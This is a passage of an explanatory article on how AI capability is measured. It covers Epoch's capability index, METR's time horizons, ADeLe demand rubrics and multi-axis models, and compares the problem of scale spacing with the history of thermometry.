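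Using open models as anchors has two further drawbacks. Open models trail the best closed ones, by about 7 points on average in an early analysis by Epoch AI. GLM-5.2 came out a week after Claude Fable 5 and scored 10 points lower, so an open upper anchor would be farther below the frontier than one chosen from the newest closed models. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to benchmarks. If an anchor's scores on familiar benchmarks overstate its capability, adding unfamiliar ones to the fit would lower its estimated capability. Because its index score is fixed, the scores of the models above it will rise instead, even though those models haven't improved.

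### Human groups on the same axis

A score of 150 means little to someone who has never used GPT-5. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore added groups of people to the data of Ho and colleagues, treating each group as if it were another AI model. It took the groups' scores from published studies and left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles. On the original scale, where GPT-5 had 2.81 in this fit, the results were:

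| | Estimated capability | When the best AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet at the time of the study |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The Lab stresses that these dates apply to well-defined technical questions and do not mean that a model can do an expert's job. Hong (2026) gives evidence for this warning in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. When Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work, none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees.

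The order of the groups looks sensible only because the Lab removed some benchmarks. With all 38 included, the average human came out above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. Researchers had mostly given ordinary people common-sense tests, which are easy for humans but were long hard for AI models, and had given experts difficult science questions. Because the fit estimates difficulty mainly from AI models' scores, ordinary people's results counted as success on very hard tasks. When the Lab filled in the missing scores with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, who still ranked higher than the Lab thought right.

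Most groups also have only two to four scores. The top performer's place depends on two people, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the best player of GeoBench. Even a well-defined group scores differently in different studies. Experts who had or were pursuing doctorates scored 81.2 percent on GPQA Diamond's science questions in one study, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7 percent.

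## Anchoring difficulty to people: working time and rated demands

On the Epoch index, a task's difficulty comes mostly from the scores of the AI models that attempt it, which partly explains the human groups' odd positions on the scale. Two other methods set a task's difficulty before any model has tried it. METR pays people to do the task and records how long they need. In the ADeLe method, a language model rates the task's demands using written descriptions of each level.

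### Timing people

In early 2026 METR's test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times them by hiring skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, and asking them to work as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, or 3 hours.

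*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The people METR hires have never seen the project. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

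### Reading a horizon off the curve

METR then has each model attempt every task several times and fits the logistic curve from educational testing, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

expected success = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the slope, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its expected success is 50 percent. The estimates of h and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

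Suppose a model solves 80 percent of 30-minute tasks and 20 percent of 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 0.25, a factor of 16, while the human time rises by a factor of 16, so the slope is 1. The curve crosses 50 percent halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes, which is the model's time horizon. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which for this model is 30 minutes.

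A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of solving a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

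METR bases task difficulty on people's working time, so it can fit each model separately. Adding a new model doesn't change the older models' horizons, whereas on the Epoch index it can change every score except the two anchors. The older horizons do change when METR changes the tasks.

### A revised set of tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, many of them because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, with these results for five of them:

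| | Old suite, minutes (confidence interval) | New suite, minutes (confidence interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

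Horizons fell for old models and rose for new ones, which is the stretching Costa found in the same revision. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or 4 doublings. On the new suite, it was 59 times as long, or nearly 6 doublings. METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time, measured on models since 2023, dropped from 165 days to 131.

Both versions measure tasks in minutes of human working time, but they use different sets of tasks. Two tasks can each take a person an hour and still differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so a horizon depends on which hour-long tasks the testers happened to collect. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It also changed the human time recorded for 26 of the tasks it kept.

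METR switched to different testing software at the same time. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, a small bridge study like those NAEP used after its reading anomaly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. All the differences were well within the confidence intervals, and METR concluded that the software accounted for little of the overall change.

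Nineteen of the 33 models on the old scale have no horizon on the new one. METR skipped some because they were far from the best models of their time, and others because they were no longer publicly available or would have needed major changes to the harness. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, it kept the old estimates and combined them with the new ones to draw the long-term trend.

### Beyond the longest task

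In February 2026 METR (2026) was already describing the new suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had just come out with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

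None of the tasks took people longer than 30 hours, and few came close. With so few long tasks, the data provide little evidence of where a very capable model starts to fail, and the shorter tasks largely determine the slope. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is 4 hours if the slope is 1 and 16 hours if the slope is 0.5.

In an analysis, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint toward longer tasks.

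Other reasonable choices also changed the estimates. When METR left out the 15 percent of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks among them. Results varied by a factor of about 1.5 depending on which curve was fitted. METR had also just corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The confidence interval was wide enough to cover most of these differences.

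In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR's November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR judged the model to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but this judgement does not place the model on a scale.

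METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on the longer tasks still looks exponential, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

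Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of expert work. Four attempts at a 160-hour task would take 640 hours, and a failed attempt would give no completion time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest. As models improve, the scale therefore depends increasingly on experts' guesses about how long people would take.

### Who holds the stopwatch, and who is timed

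The time a task takes varies a great deal from person to person. METR's March analysis found that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The average of four successful attempts should be closer, within a factor of about 1.7. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since a task can end up among the longest because somebody overestimated it. METR's rough correction for noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to 60 percent.

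Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose three people finish in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, as before, and a fourth gives up after 8. METR records 3 hours. If the fourth person would have needed at least 8 hours, the geometric mean is at least 3.8. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with failed attempts included and got horizons 28 to 47 percent longer.

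The same reanalysis found that METR's trend is much more reliable than its individual horizons. An error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This is because of the free choice of zero described earlier. If METR had hired people who took twice as long, every task and every horizon would be twice as long, but the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time.

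This protection fails if different people do the short tasks and the long ones. Suppose METR gives its hardest tasks to its best engineers, who work twice as fast as the people it times on short tasks. If a model's horizon rises from 1 hour to 16, it seems to have doubled 4 times. But the people who did the short tasks would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks, so measured by their working time, the horizon doubled 5 times. If the rise took 16 months, the doubling time is 3.2 months, not 4. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and has asked METR for more.

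Tools raise a similar problem, which will grow. An engineer with a good AI assistant may finish a four-hour task in two hours. If METR timed new tasks with AI-assisted engineers but kept the old times for old tasks, the new tasks would look easier than they are, and METR would underestimate the horizons of new models. Forbidding AI tools would solve this for a while, but it may eventually be hard to find professionals who still work at full speed without them.

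The kind of work matters even more than the worker. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't have one on every task that takes a person 12 hours. (Equal ratios of time may also not be equal steps in difficulty, even within software.)

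### Eighteen rubrics

A model's score of 80 percent on a mathematics competition doesn't distinguish easy problems from hard ones, so it can't be used to predict which problems the model will solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to make such predictions by describing what each question requires. Their method, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), uses 18 written rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge.

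Each rubric describes levels from 0, where the question makes no such demand, to "5+", and gives three example questions for each level. In a classic psychology puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This question may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question about which As are Es, given a chain of statements about As, Bs, Cs and Ds, may rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding minds.

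One of the two remaining rubrics, "volume", shows why a single difficulty score can mislead. Suppose a model gets simple sums right 95 percent of the time. If an exam question contains ten such sums and all ten must be correct, the model passes about 60 percent of the time. The question is harder than a single sum but needs no better arithmetic. The other rubric, "atypicality", rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorized a familiar one.

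Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each ability, they plotted a model's success rate against the demand level and took the level at which it succeeds half the time as its score. If a model solves 60 percent of questions at level 3 and 30 percent at level 4, a logistic curve through those points gives a score of about 3.3. As with METR's horizons, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

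The resulting profiles suggest why a model succeeds or fails. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because it falls short on the second scale, and its strength on the third won't help. In the tests, the main advantage of larger models was greater knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, and also, less predictably, at understanding minds. Many benchmarks demanded abilities other than those their designers meant to measure, or lacked questions at some levels.

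Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a new question's demand levels whether a given model will answer it correctly. It predicted better than programs that worked from the question's text, including fine-tuned language models, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that the levels capture something real about difficulty, since ratings that reflected only the wording of familiar benchmarks should have failed on unfamiliar ones.

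Levels that predict well can still shift when the rater changes. Zhou and colleagues found that their rater agreed well with human judgements, but it is a language model, and its provider may withdraw it. Suppose one rater puts a group of questions at level 3, and a model solves half of them. If a newer rater using the same rubric puts those questions at 2.6, the model's measured ability drops from 3 to 2.6, though neither the model nor the questions have changed. Storing the original ratings prevents this for old questions. New questions need a rater, and if the old one is gone, testers should first have the new one rate some of the old questions to measure the difference. The same applies when replacing an automated grader.

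Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe's scales to have no maximum, so that they cannot saturate. But to measure a model with an ability of 7, testers still need questions at level 7 and a rater that can tell them from questions at level 6. METR has the same problem, though writing a rubric for a higher level takes much less work than timing people on a month-long task.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a coarser set of levels in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators have five levels in each of nine areas, including language, social interaction and vision. The fifth level corresponds to full human ability. Experts judge which level current AI has reached. Their ratings give policymakers a readable summary, but a model can improve considerably without moving up a level.

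### Norming the levels on the world population

Nothing in the rubrics guarantees that level 3 in logic is as demanding as level 3 in knowledge. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to settle this by counting people. They define a question's level as

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is a base that they estimate for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that a single person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. If 2 percent of people would succeed, the level is 1.7 in base 10 but 2.8 in base 4.

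Romero and colleagues compare their choice of reference to freezing and boiling water, which people also picked because they were familiar. Claims that AI has reached "human level" usually compare a model's score with the average of whoever was easy to recruit, often students or online workers. Such averages depend on who took part, as the two expert scores on GPQA Diamond showed. The proposal avoids this problem because a share of the whole population has only one correct value at any time.

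But nobody has given these questions to the whole world. Romero and colleagues start from five public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model a question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who answered correctly, and ask what share of the world's population would do so. They instruct the model to allow for factors such as age, access to schooling, forgetting and language.

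They checked the method on groups for which they had real results, by predicting a full sample's success from a subgroup's. The best prompts gave predictions with small errors and mostly ordered the questions correctly by difficulty. After calibration, current AI models scored higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

The check is encouraging but narrow, because everyone in it had taken one of the tests. It can test how well the language model extrapolates from some 15-year-olds to others, but not how well it extrapolates to people unlike them, such as a 60-year-old farmer who left school at ten. Most of the world's population is similarly missing from the data. Direct measurement is nearly impossible at the top of the scale. With a base of 10, only one person in 100,000 can answer a level-5 question, so a random sample of a million people would contain about ten who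 could.

The reference population also changes. If better schooling raised the share of people who can solve a problem from 1 to 2 percent, the problem would fall from level 2 to level 1.7 in base 10, and so would the level of a model that solves half the problems of that kind. Testers could avoid this by tying the levels to the population of a fixed year, such as 2026, much as the water in a triple-point cell has to match a specified ocean water.

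### Body heat as a precedent

Fahrenheit also relied on people when he used body heat as a fixed point. This was convenient because instrument makers could use their own bodies, and users knew roughly what the number meant. Working time has the same appeal because people who have never heard of GPT-5 can understand "four hours of an engineer's work".

Body heat was an imprecise fixed point because healthy people differ by a degree or so, but that is only about a sixtieth of the distance between Fahrenheit's marks for ice and body heat, 32 and 96. METR's tasks run from about one second to more than 20 hours, a range of some 16 doublings. A factor of 3 between one person's working time and another's is 1.6 doublings, or a tenth of that range. By that measure, working time is a much rougher anchor than body heat, although METR can average over several people and hundreds of tasks.

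Once makers marked their thermometers using ice and boiling water instead of body temperature, they could measure body temperature like any other temperature. It is normally about 98 on the modern Fahrenheit scale, not 96, and it can vary without affecting the scale.

Testers could treat human times in the same way. They would time people on each task once, then keep the task and its recorded time fixed, even if engineers became faster. When they needed new tasks, they would have a new group of people do both the new tasks and some of the old ones. If the new group needed only two-thirds of the recorded time on the old tasks, the testers would multiply its times on the new tasks by 1.5. The unit would then be an hour of work by the people METR timed in the 2020s, with the tools they had, and testers could measure later engineers' speed on that scale.

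## What fixed points leave open: spacing and the number of scales

Fixed points set a scale's values only at those points. Thermometer makers who agreed on 0 and 100 still had to decide how to space the degrees in between, and the spacing depended on which liquid they used.

### Three liquids between the same two marks

Suppose a maker fills one tube with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, marks each in melting ice and boiling water, and divides each distance into 100 equal parts. The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100. In between they read as follows, according to Chang's figures as NYU gives them:

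| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In a bath where the mercury stands at 50, the alcohol is 6 degrees lower and the water 24 degrees lower. All three put the five baths in the same order, but they disagree about the gaps. Between 25 and 75 on the mercury thermometer there are two equal steps of 25 degrees. Alcohol rises 22 degrees and then 26 over the same steps, and water 21 and then 31. (Just above freezing, a water thermometer gets even the order wrong, because water shrinks as it warms to about 4 °C.)

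De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water. A kilogram of water at 0 °C mixed with a kilogram at 100 °C should come to 50 °C, so the best liquid is the one that reads closest to 50 in the mixture. Mercury came closest, but it was not exact. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Thermometer* (1797) reproduces De Luc's figures, which divide the heat between melting ice and boiling water into 80 parts. Mercury took 10.74 parts to rise through the first eighth of its scale and 9.44 to rise through the last. By those figures, a mercury thermometer would read about 48 °C in a mixture with exactly half the heat.

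The method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree between freezing and boiling. Checking this requires a thermometer with correctly spaced degrees, which is what De Luc was looking for. If water needed 2 percent more heat per degree in the upper half than in the lower half, the mixture would be at about 50.5 degrees, and De Luc would have blamed the thermometer for the extra half degree.

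### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked the more modest question of whether thermometers of one kind agreed with one another when they were made differently. He varied, for instance, the glass of a mercury thermometer or the density of the air in an air thermometer, as Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. If two thermometers of the same kind show different temperatures in the same bath, that kind is a poor choice for defining the scale.

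Mercury thermometers made of different glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, because glass also expands, by an amount that depends on its composition. Air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. For example, when Regnault roughly doubled the starting pressure, a reading of 324.33 became 324.20.

This made air the better standard but did not show that air spaces the degrees correctly, since thermometers of one kind can agree with each other and still share a distortion. The 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica gives Regnault's figures for mercury, which expands by one part in 55.08 between 32 and 212 °F and by one part in 54.01 between 392 and 572 °F. Mercury's expansion looks uneven in these figures because Regnault measured temperature with an air thermometer. If mercury defined the scale, its expansion would be even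 by definition and air's would look uneven.

### Thomson's two absolute scales

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson sought a scale that did not depend on any substance. He rejected defining degrees by equal additions of heat, because experiments had shown that the heat a body needs for each degree varies. He considered the air scale useful but arbitrary, because it relied on a particular gas.

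Thomson used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. A perfect engine does work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one, and the work done by each unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam or air. Thomson therefore spaced the degrees so that a unit of heat does the same work when it passes between bodies one degree apart, anywhere on the scale.

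Thomson later replaced this spacing with the definition that led to the kelvin, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in to the heat it gives out. The 1848 scale is in effect the logarithm of the modern one. If melting ice is 0 and boiling water is 100 on both scales, a bath at 50 °C is at 53.9 on the 1848 scale, and an oven at 200 °C is at 176. Absolute zero is infinitely far below melting ice on the 1848 scale and 273.15 degrees below it on the modern one.

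Both scales are independent of any substance and rank all bodies in the same order, so neither requirement could decide between them. The modern scale had the advantage of connecting simply with other measurements, since its temperatures are almost proportional to the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits Joule and Thomson's experiments with showing that Regnault's air thermometers agree with the modern scale in practice. NYU lists this approach, choosing the standard that makes the laws of heat simplest, as one of several philosophical positions on temperature.

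### Six models on two scales

Two anchor models leave the same freedom as two fixed points. The best scores on the Epoch index have risen in roughly straight lines, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially, which looks far more dramatic on a graph. Both can describe the same progress. Six invented models, released six months apart, show how, if every 5 points on the index go with exactly one doubling of the horizon, which is close to the actual rate:

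| Model | Index | Time horizon | Horizon in minutes, rescaled so that A = 130 and E = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 15 minutes | 130.0 |
| B | 135 | 30 minutes | 131.3 |
| C | 140 | 1 hour | 134.0 |
| D | 145 | 2 hours | 139.3 |
| E | 150 | 4 hours | 150.0 |
| F | 155 | 8 hours | 171.3 |

The rescaled horizon in the last column has the same anchors and order as the index. Model C is halfway between the anchors on the index but only a fifth of the way on the rescaled horizon. The two scales diverge quickly above the upper anchor. F gains 5 points on the index, like every model before it, but 21 on the rescaled horizon, more than the total gain from A to E.

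### The case that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes, against 293 for Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two models would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, which would make steady gains in ability show up as doublings. In METR's data, each additional 6 percentage points on the test suite go with roughly one doubling of the horizon.

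The index avoids this problem. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal steps come from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 percent and a rise from 88 to 95 percent each correspond to one unit of capability on the curve. If expected scores instead followed a straight line between 0 and 100 percent, the first rise would be about three times as large a gain in capability as the second. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found they fitted about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 for the curve and 0.868 for the line.

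People's impressions don't support the index's spacing either. Many were more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues estimated that the later step was possibly twice as large. They thought sparse data on the older models might partly explain the mismatch.

Lewis accepts that the shape of the curve makes little difference to the overall picture. He is more concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because designers try to write tests that separate the models of their time. This could explain why both the index and the time horizon seemed to speed up in 2024. Benchmarks released since the start of that year are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. METR's suite is similarly divided. About a quarter of its tasks are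 single software actions, and most of the others require many actions in a row. Errors accumulate over a long task, so a small improvement in reliability can raise the score a lot. For example, raising a model's reliability on each step from 90 to 95 percent raises its success rate on a ten-step task from 35 to 60 percent.

The argument depends on a seam of this kind, because a smooth change of spacing can bend a straight line into a curve but cannot create or remove a sharp corner. If the rate of progress doubles on a certain day, it also doubles that day on every smoothly related scale. So the 2024 acceleration was either real, or gradual enough to look like a corner in noisy data, or caused by an abrupt change in the scale at the level models had reached by then. Lewis calls the evidence for an abrupt change far from conclusive, since benchmarks could have become steeper while the index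 still measured capability correctly.

### What order and prediction can settle

Many questions about AI can be answered without a scale that has meaningful spacing. Vaintrob, in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, accepts using benchmark scores to rank models roughly and to record when a model first does something. Using them to say that progress is slowing, or that AI is halfway to some goal, requires meaningful spacing. In the table of invented models, every column shows D passing a person with a two-hour horizon eighteen months after A's release, but whether D is three-quarters of the way from A to E or less than half depends on the column.

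Vaintrob also accepts that some measures have natural units, including time horizons, profits earned by AI agents, and how much faster people work with AI help. Lewis would agree that hours are equal units of time, but not that twice as many hours means twice the capability. The disagreement matters little to an employer deciding which jobs to hand over, because the employer cares about the length of the task rather than an underlying ability.

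Predictions can favour one spacing over another. Suppose F has not come out yet. Extending the index in a straight line gives a prediction of 155, which means a horizon of 8 hours. Extending the horizon by the same 2 hours as last time gives a prediction of 6 hours. If F reaches 8 hours and later models continue to double the horizon, the index has the more useful spacing, because a simpler rule predicts the results. A commenter on Vaintrob's post made a similar point by asking for a case in which someone had warped an axis to straighten a trend and the trend then did not stay straight.

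The Elo system in chess originally assumed that players' performances follow a normal distribution, so it predicted too few upsets by much weaker players. According to Lewis, chess officials switched to the logistic curve because it predicted upsets better. AI benchmarks rarely show which curve fits better, because the two differ most near 0 and 100 percent, where scores are very noisy.

The best outside test of the index's spacing so far is its straight-line fit to the logarithm of METR's horizons, which has the R² of 0.85 mentioned earlier. Single benchmarks fit less well, with a median R² of 0.62, though none shared more than 13 models with METR. The index's fit is useful for forecasting horizons, but it is weaker evidence that the index measures capability in general, because both measures come from tests of similar skills and could share a distortion, as Regnault's thermometers could.

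Lewis considers economic results the least bad alternative, because people already know why they care about them. But they are no easier to extrapolate. One reader of his post remarked that, if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Lewis also grants that people can compare some gaps as well as ranks. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Such judgements can rule out an absurd spacing for capability, but they are too coarse to decide between the index and many of its close variants.

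Thermometry could progress without first finding a natural spacing for temperature. The modern scale is justified because it makes several independent laws simple at once. The Epoch index has one such regularity, its link with the logarithm of time horizons, so a claim that depends on the index's exact spacing is only as strong as that link.

### Whether there is one quantity to measure

Temperature can be measured on a single scale because two bodies that are each in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other. If a thermometer settles at 40 °C in a bath of water and also on a block of iron, no net heat will flow when someone drops the iron into the water. This holds for bodies of any size and material.

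Two AI models can each solve 60 percent of a mathematics benchmark while one solves 70 percent of a programming benchmark and the other solves 40 percent. A single capability score is a good summary only if such differences are uncommon or small.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that comparing models from several years raises these figures, because models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, though a tall ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one.

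Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it behaves like general capability. The second accounted for just enough variation to stand out from random data. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights to several vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

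The index's two anchors were at opposite ends of this second dimension. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the five most Claude-like models, and GPT-5 was among the five least. The distance between them therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. Suppose they are 2 raw units apart on the present mix, and adding many computer-use benchmarks reduces this to 1.6. A model one raw unit above GPT-5 scores 160 on the present mix. If it stays one unit above GPT-5, it scores 162.5 on the new mix, because each raw unit now equals 12.5 points instead of 10.

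Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong general dimension. One deep ability may improve performance on every task, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. The second dimension is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The difference matters for forecasts because, if the abilities are separate, developers have to invest in each one separately and cannot count on progress in one field spreading to the next.

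Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general index. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

### Four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which had earlier placed groups of people on the index, went further and replaced the single capability with four. Its formula is an extension of the logistic curve:

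expected score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ − D))).

Here g is the score a model would get by guessing, the four Cs are its abilities, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the weights w show how much the benchmark depends on each ability. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a benchmark has weights of 1 and 0.5 on two abilities and zero on the rest, a model with levels of 2 and 0 in those two abilities has the same expected score as one with levels of 0 and 4.

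The Lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each. At the end of August 2026 it reported these results:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above the average human, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
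| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | BoolQ and other older tests | Unknown, since nobody has run the most typical tests on frontier models |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis. It also explains how models can be far ahead of people on one kind of test and behind on another, a pattern that had put the human groups in an odd order on the single scale. The models' lead in science should still be interpreted with caution. On a set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent, but such questions reward broad recall across the field, and a working chemist can look things up.

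The axes are much less secure than a single index. The Lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and at first, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the Lab assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people much lower on the agentic axis, and in those runs the best models were still below the average human in fluid intelligence. These four runs fitted the scores as well as the other six. With several axes, the present data do not fully determine even the order of models and people.

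More axes also require more anchors. Two models are enough for a single scale, but four axes have 20 free numbers. Four of these set the zeros, and the other 16 set the units and directions, which are free because testers can stretch or rotate the axes and adjust the weights to match without changing any prediction. Five models with assigned positions on all four axes would fix all 20 numbers, provided the models differed in what they are good at as well as in how good they are. Five successive versions of one model that improved evenly would lie along a single line and leave the other directions free.

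## Changes in graders, judges and test conditions

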